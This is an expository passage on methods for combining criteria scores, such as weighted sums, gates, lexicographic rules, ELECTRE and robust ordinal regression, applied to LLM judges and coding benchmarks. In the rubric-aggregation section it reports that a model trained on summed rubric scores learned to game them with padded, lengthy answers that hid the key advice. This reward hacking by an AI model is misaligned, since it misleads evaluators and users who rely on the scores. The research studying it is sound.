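Penalties suit faults that should lower a score. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives an example in which a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. Two desirable properties with weights 10 and 5 score 4 and 2, contributing 50 of a possible 60 points. An undesirable property with weight −10 scores 3 and subtracts 30, leaving the answer with 20 out of 60, or 33.3%. A penalty is still compensatory, since enough good material can offset the fault. A penalty larger than the whole range of the weighted sum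 cannot be offset, so it works as a gate.

### A balanced candidate that no weighted sum selects

Suppose two criteria run from 0 to 10 and three candidates score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No candidate dominates another. If the first criterion has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the candidates' weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two sums is at least 5, so the balanced candidate never wins.

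The worst-criterion rule and the geometric mean both give the three candidates 0, 0 and 4, so both select the balanced one. A weighted sum of the square roots of the scores would also select it, since with equal weights the balanced candidate would get 2 and the others about 1.6. The failure therefore comes from combining a sum with a particular scale.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that the winner of a weighted sum with positive weights is never dominated. Conversely, every non-dominated candidate can win under suitable weights if the set of achievable scores, together with everything worse, is convex, meaning that it has no dents. In the example, (4, 4) lies in a dent below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). *SURF* (2026) tried evenly spaced weights on two curved sets of this kind. The weighted sum found only the two endpoints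 of each, while the Chebyshev rule found 16 distinct points.

With (10, 10) as its reference, the Chebyshev rule selects (4, 4) whenever the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, and an extreme candidate outside that range. The user can therefore still control the trade-off, which the plain worst-criterion rule does not allow. But the Chebyshev rule needs a reference point, normally the best achievable value on each criterion, which is seldom known in advance. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) uses a running estimate instead, so the ranking again depends on the pool. Suppose P scores (6, 3) and Q scores (4, 4), with equal weights and the best values so far as the reference. P wins, because its largest shortfall is 1 and Q's is 2. If a third candidate scores (0, 9), the reference moves to (6, 9), the largest shortfalls become 6 for P and 5 for Q, and Q wins.

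*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) avoids this when choosing the program to deploy. Its candidates are harnesses, the prompts, tools and control code around a language model that writes software. The evaluator measures how often the resulting code works and how often it resists attack, and the final choice is the harness whose lower rate is highest. This is equivalent to the Chebyshev rule with equal weights and the fixed reference (1, 1). If z₁ and z₂ are the two rates, minimizing the larger of the shortfalls ½(1 − zᵢ) maximizes the smaller zᵢ.

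The rule makes practical sense here because the user wants programs that both work and are secure, and the lower of the two rates caps the share that are both. If 80% of programs work and 60% are secure, between 40% and 60% are both. The two rates alone do not determine the exact figure.

Yu and colleagues also found that better harnesses often improved function and security together. In such cases, it matters less whether the set of achievable scores is convex, and the team values the Chebyshev rule mainly because it favors improving whichever objective is behind.

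### Scoring failures and repeated runs

KAPSO suggests giving a crash a utility of minus infinity. This works well for single runs but less well for averages, because a candidate that crashes in one run out of 20 has an average of minus infinity, the same as a candidate that always crashes.

A finite value avoids this, but it determines how much crashes lower a program's average. Suppose one program scores 0.80 when it works and crashes in 5% of runs, while another always works and scores 0.70. If a crash scores −1, the first program averages 0.71 and wins. If a crash scores −2, it averages 0.66 and loses. Both values rank a crashed run below every working one, so the user has to choose between them based on how much reliability matters.

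Averaging the runs before combining the criteria can also change the result. Nadafian and colleagues define the target as the average utility of the separate runs, and distinguish it from the utility of an averaged record. Suppose a program scores (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria in half its runs and (0.1, 0.9) in the other half. The worst-criterion rule gives every run 0.1, so the average is 0.1. Applied to the averaged record (0.5, 0.5), the rule gives 0.5, even though every run did poorly on one criterion. A weighted sum always gives the same result in either order.

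### Grading by criterion or as a whole

When quality is mostly a matter of judgement, the record is often an LLM judge's verdicts on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the task. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to turn a rubric into a number. In explicit aggregation, the judge answers yes or no on each criterion separately, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with its importance labels and gives one grade from 1 to 10.

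Gunjal and colleagues used these scores to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. Compared with a judge that graded without a rubric, it gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physicians' criteria, and up to 7% on a science test. These figures measure the benefit of using a rubric, not the difference between the two kinds of aggregation, since both use one.

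*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, since it kept the medical criteria word for word and changed only the aggregation. An LLM judge scored the trained models on coverage, which uses HealthBench's criteria for each question, and on appropriateness, which uses physicians' criteria held out from training. Figures for trained models are averages over three training runs.

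| Training score | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria in groups, each group all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The weighted sum did worst of the three trained versions on both measures. Its weakness was that gains on some criteria could offset failures on others. Before training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and found that naming an extra item without analysing it raised the summed score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. The trained model learned to write long answers in which the decision was hard to find. When told that a baby had a fever, it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physicians' criteria. Shorter answers (27.1) and different weights (25.3) helped little.

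Even so, the single grade recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness. The criteria may explain some of the rest. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also trained on summed rubric scores in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. They attribute this to faults the rubric did not cover. The effect also varies by subject. In science, neither regrouping the criteria nor using a single grade recovered more than 3.2 points, while in writing the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

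Aggregation seems to matter much less when the answers already exist and no model is learning to exploit the rule. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) held criteria and verdicts fixed and tried four weighting schemes, some of which combined criteria in nested groups. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed between 71.3% and 73.3% across two judges. This shows that refining the weights achieves little, but they did not test larger changes of rule, such as a gate or a single overall grade. Fan and colleagues similarly found that, across ten settings, the official importance weights gave fewer fully correct rankings than equal weights in four and made no difference in two.

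Asking for separate grades also introduces errors. Huynh and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human graders on how well answers followed instructions, using a rank correlation on which 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.536 for one overall grade, 0.464 when each criterion had its own request, and only 0.167 when one request covered all the criteria, because the judge tended to answer yes throughout. The comparison is imperfect because the judge's overall grades were compared with human overall grades, and its criterion grades with human criterion grades. On essays, neither approach was consistently better. The gap between 0.464 and 0.167 supports the practice in *Autorubric* (2026) of grading each criterion in its own request, so that one verdict does not affect the next.

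An overall grade lets the judge notice when an answer fails at the one thing that mattered, but readers can no longer see the weights the judge applied. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps separate verdicts but records which criteria depend on others before computing the score. For instance, an explanation of a dose need not earn full credit when the dose is wrong.

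### What a number makes possible

Grading 100 candidates takes 100 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 4,950. If the comparisons are known to be transitive, 99 are enough to find the best candidate, but an LLM judge's comparisons are not guaranteed to be transitive. Grades also rank all 100 candidates, which helps a search that needs several parents.

Numbers can be averaged over runs and tasks. *LifeSearch* (2026) divides the weight of the criteria met by the total weight for each task and then averages over tasks, so a task with 40 criteria counts no more than one with five. A user can also set a threshold, such as stopping the search at 0.9, which requires more than knowing that X beats Y. If the tests, scales and judge stay the same, scores from last month's search can be compared with today's. Scores can't be compared this way when the scales are taken from the pool, because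 0.75 may describe very different programs in different pools.

Explicit weights are also open to inspection. A colleague who thinks latency counts for too little can change its weight and recompute every score from the stored records without rerunning any programs. In the gated example with F, doubling the weight on readability puts A back in front, 0.81 to 0.74. The user then knows that the choice between A and B depends on how much they value readable code.

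## Comparing records by fixed rules

A comparator takes two measurement records, x and y, and returns a win for one of them, a tie, or no verdict. It often doesn't need a common scale for accuracy, latency and readability, which all the scores in the previous section required. The table lists six comparators that follow fixed rules.

| Rule | When x beats y | Complete | Transitive | Compensatory |
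|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | x is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one | No | Yes | No |
| Gate | x meets a condition and y does not; otherwise another rule decides | If the other rule is | If the other rule is | Not for a failed condition |
| Lexicographic order | x is better on the most important criterion on which they differ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lexicographic order with a tolerance | As above, but small differences don't count | Yes | No | Only for losses within the tolerance |
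| Counting criteria won | x is better on more criteria than y | Yes | No | Yes, whatever the sizes of the gains and losses |
| Outranking with a veto | x is at least as good on enough criteria and far behind on none, and the same is not true of y | No | No | Up to the veto |

### Dominance and gates

A program can check dominance in one pass through the criteria, noting whether x is better on any of them and whether y is. If only one is better on any criterion, it wins. If neither is, they tie, and if both are, the pair is undecided. Among candidates A to D, this rule decides only between A and D. A gain on one criterion can't make up for a loss on another, so even if C ran 20 times as fast as A, its two failed tests would leave the pair undecided.

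A gate places every record that meets a condition above every record that does not, and another rule ranks the records within each group. If the condition is passing all 50 tests and the other rule ranks by the average on the fixed scales from the previous section, A comes first with 0.57, followed by D with 0.53, B with 0.40, and then C.

Giving a failed criterion a score of 0 works as a gate under a geometric mean, because a single 0 makes the whole mean 0. It doesn't work under an ordinary average, so C could win the equal-weight comparison with a 0 for tests. Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues note this difference in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a review of ways to measure national wellbeing.

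*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark from the AI company Cognition that uses a gate followed by a weighted sum. Open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, marked some criteria as "blockers". A solution that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other solution scores the total weight of the criteria it meets. All failing solutions therefore tie, however many blockers they fail. This is acceptable in a benchmark, but in a search whose early candidates all fail, the scores would give no basis for choosing among them. The search would also need a rule for failing candidates, such as ranking them by the number of blockers they pass.

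### Lexicographic order and tolerances

The tests-first rule from the earlier sections is lexicographic and ranks the four candidates B, A, D, C. The weakness of such rules is that a tiny difference on a more important criterion outweighs any difference on a less important one. For example, a program with 84.01% accuracy ranks above one with 84.00%, even if it takes ten times as long to respond.

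*A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) credits the psychologist Amos Tversky with a 1969 version that ignores differences up to a fixed threshold. With a three-point tolerance on accuracy, A and B count as equally accurate, so A beats B on latency. B still beats D, which is four points less accurate, and A becomes the overall winner.

The tolerance can also produce a cycle. Suppose three programs pass every test, and the rule compares them first on accuracy, with a one-point tolerance, and then on latency.

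| Program | Accuracy | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| J | 80.0% | 100 ms |
| K | 80.8% | 120 ms |
| L | 81.6% | 140 ms |

J and K differ in accuracy by only 0.8 points, so J wins on latency. K beats L for the same reason. But L is 1.6 points more accurate than J, so L beats J. Tversky found cycles like this when people compared gambles, although more recent experiments have not conclusively supported the finding.

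A search may keep an incumbent, the best candidate found so far, and replace it whenever a new candidate beats it. With J, K and L, whichever program arrives last wins. If instead ten new programs arrive in turn, each slightly faster and 0.8 points less accurate than the one before, each replaces the incumbent. The search then loses eight points of accuracy, even though no single replacement loses more than one point.

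Rounding accuracy down to whole points before comparing removes the cycle. J and K both become 80%, so J beats K on latency, and L beats both with 81%. However, the cutoffs are arbitrary, since 80.9% counts as equal to 80.0% but lower than 81.1%.

Another remedy is to measure the tolerance from the best score in the pool. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, did this with programs that AlphaEvolve wrote to predict the moves of people and LLMs in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The search rewarded both accurate prediction and simple code. Many of the non-dominated programs predicted about equally well but varied in complexity, so the researchers chose the simplest one whose prediction score was within 0.005 of the best. Random guessing scores one third on the same scale.

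This "simplest-but-best" rule cannot cycle, because it ranks the qualifying programs by a single number. However, its choice between two programs can depend on which others are in the pool. For J, K and L, a similar rule would pick the fastest program within one point of the best accuracy. L has the best accuracy, 81.6%, so only K and L qualify, and the rule picks K. Without L, the best accuracy is 80.8%, so J also qualifies, and the rule picks J. Removing L, which was not chosen, changes the choice from K to J, and this violates condition α from the earlier section on utilities.

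The rule prevents the gradual loss of accuracy described above. As long as the search stores the best accuracy it has seen, its choice is never more than one point below that value.

### Counting criteria won

Counting the criteria each record wins puts C first, followed by A, D and B. C beats each of the others by three criteria to one. A beats B by two to one, with a tie on tests, and D beats B by the same margin.

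The sizes of the differences do not affect the result. If C passed three tests instead of 48, it would still beat A by three criteria to one. da Silva Vieira and colleagues cite Fishburn's (1976) strict definition, under which counting is non-compensatory because the result depends only on which criteria each candidate wins. In the broader sense used here, counting is compensatory because C's three wins make up for its loss on tests. Under either definition, as the review warns, counting does not protect against a very poor result on one criterion. The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides its measurements. For example, reporting average and worst-case latency separately counts speed twice.

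Counting is majority rule with criteria in place of voters, so it can produce the Condorcet paradox described earlier. In this example, higher numbers are better.

| Record | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| S | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| T | 1 | 3 | 2 |

R beats S, S beats T and T beats R, each by two criteria to one.

### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

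In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general limit on voting rules that also applies to combining criteria. Suppose a rule uses only each criterion's ranking of three or more candidates, and must turn any combination of rankings into one complete and transitive ranking. It should place x above y whenever every criterion does. Its ranking of x and y should depend only on how the criteria rank those two, and no single criterion should always determine the result. No rule can meet all these conditions.

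Each comparator lacks at least one desirable property. Counting the criteria that favor each candidate does not always give a transitive order, and dominance is incomplete because it leaves some pairs unranked. A lexicographic order follows its first criterion whenever two candidates differ on it, regardless of the other criteria. Adding up each candidate's positions in the rankings gives a complete and transitive order, but introducing a third candidate that falls between x and y on some criteria can reverse the order of x and y.

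Some of these conditions matter less for criteria than for voters. A society has good reason to reject a rule under which one person always prevails, but nobody is wronged when an evaluator puts tests ahead of latency. A lexicographic order may therefore be a reasonable solution, provided the user has such a priority.

Scoring criteria on a common scale is another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, because the scores include information that rankings leave out. With fixed weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three criteria, records R, S and T score 2.3, 1.9 and 1.8. Different weights may change the order, but no weights can produce a cycle. A weighted sum on fixed scales also meets Arrow's other conditions as long as more than one criterion has enough weight to affect the result. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing the sizes of differences within each criterion does not avoid the impossibility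 if differences on separate criteria cannot be compared, so the user must decide, for example, how many milliseconds a point of accuracy is worth.

### Outranking with a veto

Bernard Roy and colleagues began developing the ELECTRE family of methods in the 1960s, after they ran into problems with weighted sums while advising companies. Under these methods, a candidate can win by being better on most criteria, unless it is much worse on one. In *ELECTRE-Score*, Figueira, Greco and Roy (2019) explain that x outranks y if there is enough support for the claim that x is at least as good as y and no strong objection to it.

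The support, called concordance, is the total weight of the criteria on which x is at least as good as y. The objection is a veto, which applies if x is worse than y on any criterion by more than a set amount. The method tests each pair in both directions, so the result is a win, a tie or an undecided pair, as with any "at least as good as" relation.

Suppose the four criteria have equal weight, the required concordance is 0.7, and a candidate that passes at least two fewer tests than its rival triggers the veto.

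| Pair | Concordance in each direction | Veto | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.75 for A, 0.50 for B | None | A wins |
| A and D | 1.00 for A, 0.50 for D | None | A wins |
| D and B | 0.75 for D, 0.50 for B | None | D wins |
| C and any of the others | 0.75 for C, 0.25 for the other | Against C | Undecided |

Without the veto, C would beat all three. The veto only stops C from winning, whereas a gate would make C lose. Whether the veto applies also depends on how many tests the rival passed. If A had passed only 49, C would be one test behind, so the veto would not apply and C would beat A.

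Later versions make the objection gradual. Each criterion on which x is behind gets a discordance d, which rises from 0 to 1 as the gap approaches the veto threshold. If d is greater than the concordance c, the method multiplies c by (1 − d)/(1 − c). For C against A, c is 0.75. If discordance starts to rise as soon as C is behind and reaches 1 at a gap of 2.5 tests, the two failed tests give d = 0.8. The result is 0.75 × 0.2/0.25 = 0.6, below the required 0.7, so C does not outrank A. If discordance reached 1 only at a gap of four tests, d would be 0.5, the concordance would stay at 0.75, and C would outrank A. The user therefore still has to judge how serious two failed tests are.

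Outranking can also produce cycles. Records R, S and T each have a concordance of 0.67 against the record they beat, so a required concordance of 0.6 keeps the cycle and one of 0.7 leaves all three pairs undecided. Figueira and colleagues acknowledge that intransitivity may be "quite frequent" and that other candidates can affect how a pair is ranked. They recommend scoring methods instead when every criterion is numerical and precisely measured and the user accepts trade-offs. ELECTRE is better suited to mixed records because it can compare readability grades without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

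Their own method compares candidates with reference profiles and gives each a range of scores. In an example with five hotel sites, two sites scored between 50 and 83, two between 33 and 58, and one between 33 and 83. The ranges show how little the comparisons establish, but they do not identify a single site to choose.

da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 ways of combining criteria on invented data for ten countries. Most gave similar rankings, and the differences were largest for countries with unbalanced results and for methods that derive weights from the data. C has a similarly unbalanced record. It wins by counting, loses under a test gate, and is undecided against every rival under the veto.

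### Restricting an LLM judge

A fixed rule can also limit when an LLM judge's choice counts. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested such a rule, Evidence-Locked Derive-Gate-Repair, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents. For each question, they collected four answers from differently trained versions of a small language model and applied several selection rules to the same answers. The judge was a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

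On HotpotQA, the rule checks the most common answer, then the judge's preferred answer, then a new answer derived in a separate step. It returns the first of these that appears word for word in the retrieved documents, or the most common answer if none does. The rule ranks answers lexicographically, first by whether they appear in the documents and then by this fixed priority, so the ranking is complete and transitive.

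The rule for GSM8K instead returns a newly derived answer that has passed a consistency check, or the most common answer if there is none. It never uses the judge's preference.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. On HotpotQA, an answer had to match the reference exactly. The last column shows the results of a separate check on 30 questions, run once after the researchers had fixed the rule.

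| Selection rule | GSM8K (500 questions) | HotpotQA (300) | HotpotQA check (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4 | 15.33 | 13.3 |
| Most common answer | 55.8 | 15.33 | 20.0 |
| Judge's highest score | 56.8 | 15.67 | 10.0 |
| Evidence-Locked Derive-Gate-Repair | 58.2 | 17.33 | 26.7 |

Exact tests support the new rule's advantage over majority vote on both large sets (p = 0.036 and 0.031) and over the first answer on GSM8K (p = 0.003). They are inconclusive about its advantage over the unrestricted judge on GSM8K (p = 0.14) and HotpotQA (p = 0.06), and over the first answer on HotpotQA (p = 0.07). The gain over the judge on HotpotQA is five questions, and a bootstrap interval for it excludes zero, but the exact test does not confirm it.

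The 30-question check also does not establish any of the new rule's advantages. The judge answered three questions correctly and majority vote answered six, which is a reason for caution about giving a judge full authority, but the sample is too small to show how often a judge does such harm. The new rule kept the majority answer 22 times, took the judge's choice four times and returned a new answer four times. It never replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one.

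Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains entirely to limits on what the judge may overrule. The experiment does not isolate that effect, because the new rule can also return answers that were not among the original four. On GSM8K, all of the rule's departures from majority vote come from the extra derivation. A cleaner test would allow no new answers and compare the judge with and without the document check.

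The document check rejects a correct answer that paraphrases the source, and it can accept a wrong answer that appears there for another reason. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of Qatar?", the answer "Dubai" passes whenever the retrieved text mentions Dubai.

The researchers had first tried to improve the model. They scored each reasoning step on seven qualities, including logical validity and factual support, and used a weighted sum of the scores as part of the training reward. A step that scored below 0.5 on either of those two qualities received the lower of the two scores instead of the weighted sum. On held-out questions, training with this reward did no better than ordinary training. In a follow-up on 100 HotpotQA questions, removing any one quality changed the number of correct answers by at most one.

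Zhang and colleagues conclude that the qualities help when they restrict a choice but not when they are added together. This goes further than the evidence. The failed reward already contained a gate, and the successful selection rule relied on a word-for-word check or a new derivation instead of the seven scores. The comparison also mixes two different tasks, training a model and choosing among finished answers.

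### What a test gate misses

A gate protects only against failures its condition detects. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes for real software issues. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. They were not told who or what had written the patches.

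The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI merge rates by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing. After this adjustment, the merge rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate on average, and about half of the patches that passed would not have been merged. Some had only style problems, but others broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

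These figures do not show that AI models cannot write acceptable patches, because the models had only one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and current models may do better. The finding about test gates is more general, because the maintainers rejected patches for faults that the tests did not measure.

An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), describes such faults in more detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 patches, four of which had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and one had a fault in its core function. The reviewers estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes per patch.

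A gate can check more than behaviour. FrontierCode's blockers may also limit which files a patch changes or how it uses existing code. In one task, a program had to send all its warnings through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the other lines directly to the error stream. The output was the same, but the maintainer had set a blocker requiring consistent use of the function, because otherwise a later change to the function would affect only part of the message.

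Lu and colleagues also check the tests that a coding agent writes, by running them on the original, faulty code, where a useful test should fail. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports on a sample of performance fixes that coding agents wrote and maintainers merged. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests passed on the unfixed code, so a gate made of those tests would have accepted the original program. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured, 18 delivered the intended improvement, and nine gave no significant gain or made performance worse.

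A maintainer's decision to accept or reject a change is therefore an imperfect measure too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected code changes by AI agents and found an observable technical failure in only 126 of them. Another 110 were rejected for other reasons, and the cause was unclear in the remaining 117. Anyone who uses merge decisions to check a gate needs to know the reasons for them, which METR learned by asking its reviewers.

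Tests can also reject good work. METR checked 27 issues and found only one in which the tests had rejected a valid patch, but people had already screened that benchmark's tests for this fault. OpenAI warns that tests from real projects are sometimes too strict because developers wrote them for one particular change. A correct solution may then fail because it uses a different function name or error message. FrontierCode has an LLM adapt the tests or the program so that such details match. This makes the tests less rigid, but the result then depends partly on the LLM's edits.

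## Pairs that the stated criteria leave undecided

Programs A, B and D pass every test. Dominance does not rank A against B, because A is faster and easier to read but B is more accurate. Equal weights favour A, but the user may have no reason to weight the criteria equally. Many users know only something less precise, such as that accuracy deserves between 20% and 70% of the weight, though that is sometimes enough to decide between two programs.

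### Testing a verdict against every admissible weight

*Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) introduced robust ordinal regression, a method for people who cannot state an exact utility. In a simple version, the user describes a set of admissible weights, and a program finds the smallest and largest difference in utility between two records over that set. The program selects a winner only if both differences have the same sign, which means that one record has the higher utility under every admissible weighting.

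On the scales taken from A, B and D, A scores 0.25 for accuracy and 1 for both latency and readability. B scores 1, 0 and 0. Let w be the weight on accuracy. Latency and readability share the remaining 1 − w, and A leads by a full point on both, so it doesn't matter how they share it:

U(A) − U(B) = (1 − w) − 0.75w = 1 − 1.75w

As w rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the difference falls from 0.65 to −0.225, so the pair is undecided. If the user adds that accuracy should never have more than half the weight, the smallest difference is 0.125, and A wins without the user having to choose exact weights.

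As with exact weights, the result depends on the scales. On the fixed scales used earlier, where accuracy ran from 70% to 90%, the same range of weights gives differences from −0.03 to 0.29, so the pair is still undecided. Capping the accuracy weight at 0.6 would be enough for A to win.

Allowing weights of zero can also leave a pair undecided. A dominates D, but the two are equal on readability. If readability could take all the weight, the smallest difference between their weighted scores would be 0, and A would not strictly beat D. Requiring a small minimum for every weight prevents this.

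Greco and colleagues doubt that people can easily see how limits on weights affect a ranking, so they ask users to compare a few candidates instead. Suppose the user prefers a program with 82% accuracy and 120 ms latency to an equally readable one with 84% and 160 ms. On the gated scales, each difference is half a point, so latency must have more weight than accuracy. Accuracy then has less than half the total weight, so A beats B, although the user never compared them.

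This inference assumes that every point of accuracy is worth the same. Greco and colleagues drop that assumption and consider every value function that adds up separate values for the criteria, never falls when a criterion improves, and agrees with the user's comparisons. The step from 81% to 82% might then be worth more than the next two points together, in which case B could still win.

Their method solves linear programs to find the largest and smallest differences in value between the two records in each pair. One record is *necessarily* at least as good as another if every compatible function ranks it at least as high, and *possibly* at least as good if at least one function does. Necessary preference is transitive but can leave pairs undecided, as with the families of utilities described earlier, while possible preference covers every pair but need not be transitive. Before the user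 has compared any records, necessary preference is the same as dominance. Each comparison that dominance does not already settle adds at least one pair to the necessary relation and removes at least one from the possible relation. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) uses the same two relations to avoid relying on a single fitted value function.

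Sometimes no additive function fits all the user's comparisons. The user may have made a mistake, changed their mind, or considered an unlisted criterion. Their preferences may also be non-additive, for example if one criterion acts as a veto. To resolve the conflict, the software can look for the smallest set of comparisons to withdraw, or the user can accept a function that contradicts some of them.

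### Judges that supply the missing trade-off

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to check LLM judges. Many rubrics list criteria without specifying how to trade them off. If each of two answers is better on at least one criterion, such a rubric does not determine a winner, and a judge that picks one has added a premise. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge does not state the premise.

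One example is a question about how to get to campus. One answer gives two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other briefly recommends a single option. The first answer leads by 0.70 to 0.30 when the weights favour detail, and the second leads by the same margin when they favour a short, definite answer.

The TradeoffBench benchmark separates an evaluator's ability to follow a rule from its ability to read the answers. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to 700 simple problems, such as choosing the larger of 66 and 11. A program checks each answer on five yes-or-no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. One answer dominates in 2,566 pairs, the answers are equal in 289, and the remaining 1,345 are conflicts, in which each answer meets a criterion that the other fails.

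In the main test, the judges saw only a list showing which answer was better on each criterion, or whether the two were tied, and not the answers themselves. The prompt required the verdict "underdetermined" whenever the criteria conflicted, and it ruled out weights, priorities and majority votes.

Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, judged every dominance and equality pair correctly. The rule forbade naming a winner on conflict pairs, but the models did so in between 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81% (GLM-4-9B) of cases.

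Pan and colleagues then swapped the two answers and repeated the test. Across the six models, a model chose the same answer both times in 577 cases. In all of them, it chose the answer that was ahead on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned this majority rule. No model made a stable choice when the criteria split evenly.

Many of the other unsupported verdicts depended on the order of the answers. GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer came first in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts and made a stable choice in 176. Mistral-Small-24B made no stable choices. The range of 9% to 81% therefore measures how often the models broke the rules, and only some of those verdicts reflect a consistent trade-off.

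Reasoning almost eliminated unsupported winners. Three open-weight models with reasoning switched on judged all 243 possible lists in several formats. They named an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments and passed all 3,402 checks on dominance and equality. Without reasoning, one of the three, Qwen3-8B, named a winner in 79% of the conflicts in one format. When the criterion results are already known, a few lines of code can apply the rule without error, so an LLM is unnecessary.

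A judge usually has to read the answers as well. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, read the text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. It named no winners when the prompt stated the rule, but it named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases when the prompt left the trade-off open and allowed any verdict.

| Criteria favouring each answer | Cases | Winner named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5% |
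| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever the split was uneven and the model selected a winner, it selected the answer ahead on more criteria. In 119 of the 400 cases (29.8%), its output did not include the trade-off behind the verdict.

That figure partly reflects the prompt, which allowed an explanation but did not ask for the trade-off. In 52 of the 119 cases, the model gave no explanation. Many users would accept the winner of a four-to-one split, but a user who reads only the verdict cannot tell whether it follows from the rubric or from weights the judge supplied.

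Ordinary prompts make such verdicts very common. When Pan and colleagues asked the six smaller models which answer was better overall and allowed ties, the models named a winner in 97% to 100% of the 849 conflicts examined.

Stating the rule does not correct a judge that scores the criteria differently from people. Pan and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a collection of human comparisons of AI answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They used 23 pairs where four raters agreed which answer was ahead on each criterion and the criteria favored different answers. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. In those cases the models had followed the rule, because their own criterion scores showed one answer dominating.

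The human verdicts on these 23 pairs also support the idea that the criteria don't fully determine which answer is better. On seven of the pairs, raters who agreed about every criterion preferred opposite answers overall. This never happened on the comparable pairs where one answer dominated or the two were equal.

### Whether supported verdicts agree with people

A verdict that follows from the criteria may still differ from what a particular person wants. Pan and colleagues measured this in MultiPref by applying dominance to human scores, without an LLM. Dominance based on a rater's own criterion scores contradicted that rater's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). Dominance based on the average of the other three raters' scores contradicted the same rater's preference in 780 cases (28.8%).

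One other rater's scores gave 29.9% disagreement in a separate comparison of 2,175 cases, so averaging was not the cause. The raters' own scores may have an unfair advantage, because people who already have an overall preference may score the criteria to match it. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that an evaluator that scores the criteria with an LLM or a colleague may not match the user's choice.

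In the second data set, HUMAINE, people compared AI models on four criteria, including task performance and safety, and named an overall winner. Dominance decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Pan and colleagues then declared a trade-off that settled more pairs, requiring every criterion to have between 20% and 40% of the weight.

This range settles every three-to-one conflict, because three criteria together have at least 60% of the weight and the fourth has at most 40%. It does not settle a two-to-one conflict with the fourth criterion tied, because the two criteria together could have the same weight as the one opposing them, at 40% each. Coverage rose to 80.5%.

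The table combines these results with those of a simple majority rule, which also decides the two-to-one conflicts. The last column counts only comparisons in which the person preferred one model overall.

| Pairs | Number | Verdicts that contradicted the person |
|---|---|---|
| One model dominates | 23,732 | 0.9% |
| Three criteria to one | 756 | 3.9% |
| Two criteria to one, one tied | 2,222 | 13.1% |
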